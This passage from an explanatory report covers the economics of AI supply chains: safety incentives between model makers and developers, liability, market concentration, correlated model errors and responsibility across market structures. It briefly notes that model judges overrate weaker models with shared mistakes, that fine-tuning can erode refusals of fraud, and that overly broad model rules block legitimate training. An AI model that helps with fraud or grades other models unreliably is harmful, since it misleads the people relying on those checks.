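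Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how often weak rules have backfired. But a regulator doesn't have to settle the dispute, because moderate minimum safety standards for both layers, each set somewhat above what companies already do, raise safety in the original game and don't lower it in Tsoy's. The rule to avoid is one that requires slightly less of application developers than they already deliver and nothing of model makers.

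### Harm that no customer pays for

In both games, firms benefit financially from safety, either because customers pay more for it or because accidents cost them less. Neither game includes a player like Hugging Face, which was harmed by a test it had no part in and could not influence through prices.

Integration helps less when customers pay little for safety. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, an integrated company's safety level equals the amount customers pay for each unit of safety, and two separate companies with an equal split reach half of that. Suppose customers pay 0.2 for each unit, each unit also spares outsiders harm worth 0.8, and the product's performance earns enough to keep the companies in business. The best level for companies, customers and outsiders together is 1, but the integrated company chooses 0.2 and the separate companies reach 0.1. If customers pay nothing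 for safety, both arrangements produce none.

Liability can supply the missing reward. If the integrated company has to pay outsiders for the harm it causes them, it chooses 1. Two separate companies that split this payment equally reach only 0.5, because each again bears half of the consequences. If each had to pay the full amount, they would reach 0.9, but together they would pay twice the harm. Companies would be unlikely to agree to that among themselves. A regulator could act as the outsider in Holmstrom's scheme and impose it through fines, though a small company might not survive them.

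Tsoy considers direct harm to consumers in an appendix and finds that counting it doesn't always justify more investment. Safer models lower the firms' costs, so the firms sell more. If most of the harm is of a kind that data can't prevent, those extra sales cause more of it.

Catastrophic risks fall outside both games. Tsoy deliberately covers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer as safety data grows, and a disaster unlike anything in the data may not become rarer in the same way. A company also can't pay damages beyond what it is worth. If a disaster would cost $500 billion and the responsible company is worth $50 billion, its owners stand to lose only a tenth of that cost in a lawsuit. Merging the model maker with the application developer would raise the sum they could lose, but probably not by enough. For harm on that scale, a rule that companies must meet before release has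 an advantage over liability because it doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay afterwards.

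## What changes when many products depend on a few models

Both economic games had a single model maker. Real application developers have more choice, but it is hard to say how much because most supply contracts are private. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs as much of the supply network as possible from public documents.

### A map made from public documents

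The researchers started with 36 model makers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A program searched Google for each one's deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, and collected more than 13,000 documents. An AI model read each document twice and listed the relationships described in it, such as one company supplying, financing or buying another. After merging different names for the same organization and dropping organizations that appeared fewer than three times, the researchers had 4,520 organizations and about 37,000 links. They tried to verify 50 of the AI model's records by hand. Forty-five were correct, one listed an established relationship as a proposal, and they could not verify the other four.

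Counting an organization's direct links is the simplest way to measure dependence, but following the chain further downstream is more informative about safety. OpenAI had 311 direct supply links, as either supplier or customer, and 852 organizations were within two steps of it. At least 541 of those organizations therefore had no recorded supply link with OpenAI itself. ByteDance, for example, reached OpenAI's models through a license from Microsoft. Not every indirect link passes on an OpenAI model, but when one does, OpenAI may not know who is using the model.

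To measure concentration, the researchers borrowed an index that antitrust authorities apply to markets, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

HHI = Σ *s*ᵢ²,

where *s*ᵢ is organization *i*'s share of the links. If *n* organizations have equal shares, the index is 1/*n*. Its inverse is therefore the number of equal-sized organizations that would produce the same score.

| Layer | Organizations | Share of links held by the top 10% | Equal-sized organizations with the same score |
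|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |
| All layers | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |

The count behind the figure of 27.6 includes customers, so a bank that announces a deal with OpenAI is one of the 1,204 organizations in the model layer. The figure therefore doesn't show how many model makers a bank can choose from. A small trial counts as much as a contract worth billions, and Cen and colleagues expect that shares of revenue would show more concentration. They give no separate figure for applications, so the map can't show whether that layer is less concentrated than the one above it.

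The paper also concludes that concentration is rising, but its measures conflict. The top 10% of organizations gained a larger share of the links. However, the number of equal-sized organizations that would produce the same level of concentration also rose, which on its own would indicate less concentration. Both can happen in a growing network if many small companies join at the edges while the group of large ones also expands.

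### Why few companies train the best models

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, explained the tendency toward few model makers mainly by costs. Training a model costs a great deal, and serving one more user costs very little. If training costs *F* and each user costs *c* to serve, the average cost for *n* users is

*F*/*n* + *c*.

If a model costs $1 billion to train and $2 a year per user to run, a company with 10 million users has to earn $102 from each to cover its costs in the first year, while one with 100 million needs only $12. The smaller company can't match the larger one's price without losing money. Chips, data and experts are also scarce. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, in which one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. They expected intense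 competition among less capable models.

Three years later, the market has a few leaders and no monopoly. Of 162 businesses that named their main platform for building agents in an August survey, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Two companies hold 70% of the $34 billion market for business coding tools (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). Customers do move between the leaders. Spending data from US companies show a shift between OpenAI and Anthropic (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*).

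The prediction about older and weaker models has held up better. They have become much cheaper, unlike the newest ones, and open-weight models have added many more suppliers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examines traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Open-weight models handled about a third of that traffic by late 2025. Two DeepSeek models had accounted for over half of the open-weight traffic a year earlier, but by the end of the study no single model accounted for more than a quarter of it.

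A third is probably too high for the whole industry, because OpenRouter attracts people who like to choose among models. The researchers also worked for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z. Still, an airline that needs only a competent model to answer refund questions has plenty of suppliers, while a company that needs the most capable model for an agent that does difficult tasks has only a handful. The second company's product can also do more damage.

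### One repair, one fault

A host can fix its model for every product that uses it, and a regulator has few companies to watch. Vipra and Korinek suggested regulating the leading model makers somewhat like utilities, with standards for safety, disclosure and equal access. They also warned that a few very powerful companies may gain too much influence over their regulators.

A model's wide use also increases the harm done by an overly broad rule. A rule against describing scams would protect some customers, but it would also disable a bank's course that teaches staff to recognize them.

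Faults can even spread beyond the supplier's own customers. Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which hospitals use one company's model to turn doctors' speech into notes and a second company's model to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis from those notes. The first company releases an update that is better overall but mistranscribes a few medical terms from doctors with certain accents. The sepsis model now misses patients, and several hospitals cancel their contracts for it, although nobody has changed it. The speech company may never learn that it caused the problem.

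### A faulty update and 1,000 applications

How much worse is it to have one supplier than ten? Imagine 1,000 applications that run on hosted models, with either one supplier serving them all or ten suppliers serving 100 each. Every month, each supplier releases an update that has a 1% chance of containing a fault, which would affect every application using that supplier.

| | One supplier | Ten suppliers with unrelated faults | Ten suppliers with some shared faults |
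|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty applications a month | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least 100 applications fail | 1% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail together | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.2% |

The average harm is the same in every column. Failures happen almost ten times as often with ten suppliers as with one, but they are small, while a single supplier's rare failures affect everyone. In the last column, there is a 0.2% chance each month that all ten updates contain the same fault, and each update also has about a 0.8% chance of a fault of its own.

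Simultaneous failure matters if it makes each failure worse. An airline whose chatbot breaks can send passengers to its call center, but if every airline's chatbot breaks at once, passengers can't turn to another airline, and companies that share a call center will overwhelm it. If harm grows with the square of the number of failed applications, relying on one supplier leads to about nine times the expected harm of relying on ten suppliers whose faults are unrelated.

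A single supplier can get much of the benefit of variety by releasing an update in stages, starting with, say, 100 of 1,000 applications. If the update has a fault and each of those 100 applications has a 1% chance of reporting it on any given day, the supplier has a 63% chance of hearing about it on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. If the supplier then stops the release in time, the other 900 applications never receive the faulty version. But this works only for faults that customers notice and report, and it doesn't address weaknesses that were in the model from the start.

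### Whether ten suppliers really fail separately

The middle column of the table is too optimistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of models. In one of its datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random.

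Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. An airline that buys two of the best models for safety may therefore get models whose mistakes overlap more than those of two mediocre ones.

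Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, around 20% received none. Some of these shared rejections are legitimate, since a poor application should fail everywhere. But if one model misjudges a qualified person, applying to other employers helps less than their number suggests. *Picking on the same person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) had proposed a way to measure how often systems built from shared components reject the same people, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains.

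*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether such agreement proves models are too alike depends on what researchers count as independent and on which models and questions they compare. Some questions are so hard that many models will get them wrong, which is a good objection to blaming shared training data. But an airline choosing a backup model still has a problem, because when both models fail on the same question, its passengers get a wrong answer from either one, whatever the cause.

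Shared mistakes also weaken a common safety check, in which one model grades another. In the same study by Kim and colleagues, a model acting as judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself because it made some of the same mistakes. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company. People should check at least a sample of the judge's decisions.

### Bargaining power and switching

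A customer with few alternatives may be unable to demand test results or a fair share of liability. Hopkins and colleagues warn that suppliers can then refuse to negotiate and use terms that disclaim responsibility. Competition among the leading suppliers gives large customers some leverage, at least over price. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic has been strict about discounts, which has given OpenAI an opening to be more flexible.

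Customer complaints may also have changed Anthropic's data policy. By early September 2026 Anthropic had removed its unpopular 30-day data-retention rule for the time being, according to Stratechery's Ben Thompson. If complaints were the reason, Anthropic had less power over its customers than the rule first suggested. The change gave customers more privacy but did not clearly improve safety, because Anthropic lost logs that could have helped it detect harm.

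Customers should have a stronger position when they can easily leave a supplier. Aubakirova and colleagues found that new open-weight models could win substantial use on OpenRouter within weeks. But use responded only weakly to price, and some early users of a model stayed far longer than later ones, apparently because it suited their work.

Customers can discipline suppliers by switching only over things they notice, and they notice a price increase more easily than a decline in care. A supplier that cuts its safety testing to lower its price could therefore win customers from a competitor that keeps testing thoroughly.

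Frequent switching also makes it harder for a customer to know what it is running. The bank's tests used about 370 questions for each kind of risk. At that rate, an airline that tracks five risks and changes models every three months would have to judge about 7,400 answers a year from new models alone. After each change, it would also have to learn the new model's odd behaviors from experience, because no list of test questions fully captures them.

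Even choosing one open-weight model and keeping it may not be enough. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models on competing hosts and found that the same model varied sharply in quality, speed and availability between hosts. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price did not reliably predict quality. One host's version answered knowledge questions almost normally but failed badly at multi-step reasoning, so a buyer who tested only knowledge would have approved it.

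He and colleagues recommend measuring each host and using the cheapest one that passes. They did not test safe behavior, but a developer could add its own safety questions to the measurements. The developer could also keep a second model tested and ready while using only its main model day to day. It could then credibly threaten to switch, and would still get to know its main model well. Its logs should record which model and which host produced each answer, or it will have trouble tracing a complaint.

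### Price and quality competition among applications

Application developers compete with one another too, and the kind of competition affects how they use a shared model. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, modeled one model provider and two firms that fine-tune its model, such as two makers of legal assistants. The provider charges for fine-tuning and again for use. Each firm decides how much of its own data to train on, and then sets its price. Demand for the first firm's product is

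*d*₁ = 1 − *p*₁ − *a*(*p*₁ − *p*₂) + *q*₁ + *b*(*q*₁ − *q*₂).

Here *p* is price, *q* is quality, and *a* and *b* measure how readily customers switch to a competitor for a lower price and for better quality, respectively.

Stronger price competition makes products cheaper, but each firm earns less from improving quality and so has less reason to pay for fine-tuning. The provider then cuts its fine-tuning fee, which makes up for part of the lost quality. Consumers gain overall if computing or data preparation is expensive, and lose if both are cheap. Stronger competition on quality always benefits consumers, though it lowers the two firms' profits and raises the provider's.

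The effect depends on a combined cost, which is the provider's cost coefficient for computing plus twice the firms' cost coefficient for preparing data. With *b* at 1 and the original model's quality at 0, the equations imply that raising *a* from 0.5 to 1 lowers consumers' benefit by about 4% when the combined cost is 1.8 and raises it by about 16% when the combined cost is 5. As computing gets cheaper, a policy that encourages price competition is therefore more likely to leave consumers worse off.

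Consumer benefit here means the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Qian and colleagues do not model accidents or harm to anyone else. They also assume that more training data always improves the product, but fine-tuning even on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Two companies whose legal assistants compete on quality might both fine-tune heavily. Their assistants might then write better contracts but also be more likely to help with fraud. In the paper's model, this would be a pure gain. Competition on quality could improve safety only if customers could compare safety as easily as they compare contracts.

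### Three structures and the four questions

Hopkins and colleagues used their hospital example to compare market structures. If one company owns the speech model, the sepsis model and the records system, it can trace the fault and test future updates across all three. But it can also blame the hospital for using the product badly, and the hospital can't drop one part without replacing everything.

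If one company supplies both models and another runs the records system, the records company can monitor each model's inputs and outputs. It may spot the change first, though it can't repair either model. In a market of many independent companies, the hospital can easily replace the sepsis model, but the replacement will fail in the same way if it reads notes from the same speech model.

The comparison is conceptual, but the four questions about responsibility give similar answers for foundation models:

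| Question | Integrated company | Hosted model with many applications | Open-weight chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have prevented the harm? | The company, at every layer | The maker, for faults in the model; the developer, for instructions, tools and filters | The maker before release; afterwards, whoever fine-tunes, hosts or sells the model |
| Who could have noticed it? | The company's own teams, and few outsiders | The host, across many products, if it keeps logs; the developer, in its own product | The developer and its host; the maker only if someone reports it |
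| Who had a duty to act? | The company | Usually the developer toward its users; the maker under whatever law applies to models | Mostly the company that sells the product |
| Who bears the cost? | The injured person, then the company if they can prove their case | The injured person, then usually the developer, which may be unable to recover it from the maker | The injured person, then the developer, with often nobody else to pursue |

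A company that builds both the model and the product has the fewest gaps between what it can control and what it is responsible for, but a user who is hurt depends on that company for nearly all the evidence. When a developer builds on a hosted model, the model's maker can do the most to repair a fault, while the developer usually answers to the customer. This arrangement works if the developer passes complaints to the maker and the maker warns the developer about problems, but many developers have only a standard contract to ensure that this happens.

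An open-weight model has one advantage over a hosted model, which is that no one else can change a company's own copy. A hospital that tests a copy and runs it on its own computers can rely on the results as long as it doesn't change the copy or the system around it. For the same reason, repairs spread slowly. If 1,000 companies each run the same faulty model in one product and 90% install a corrected version within a month, 100 products still have the fault, and the model's maker may have no list of who owns them.
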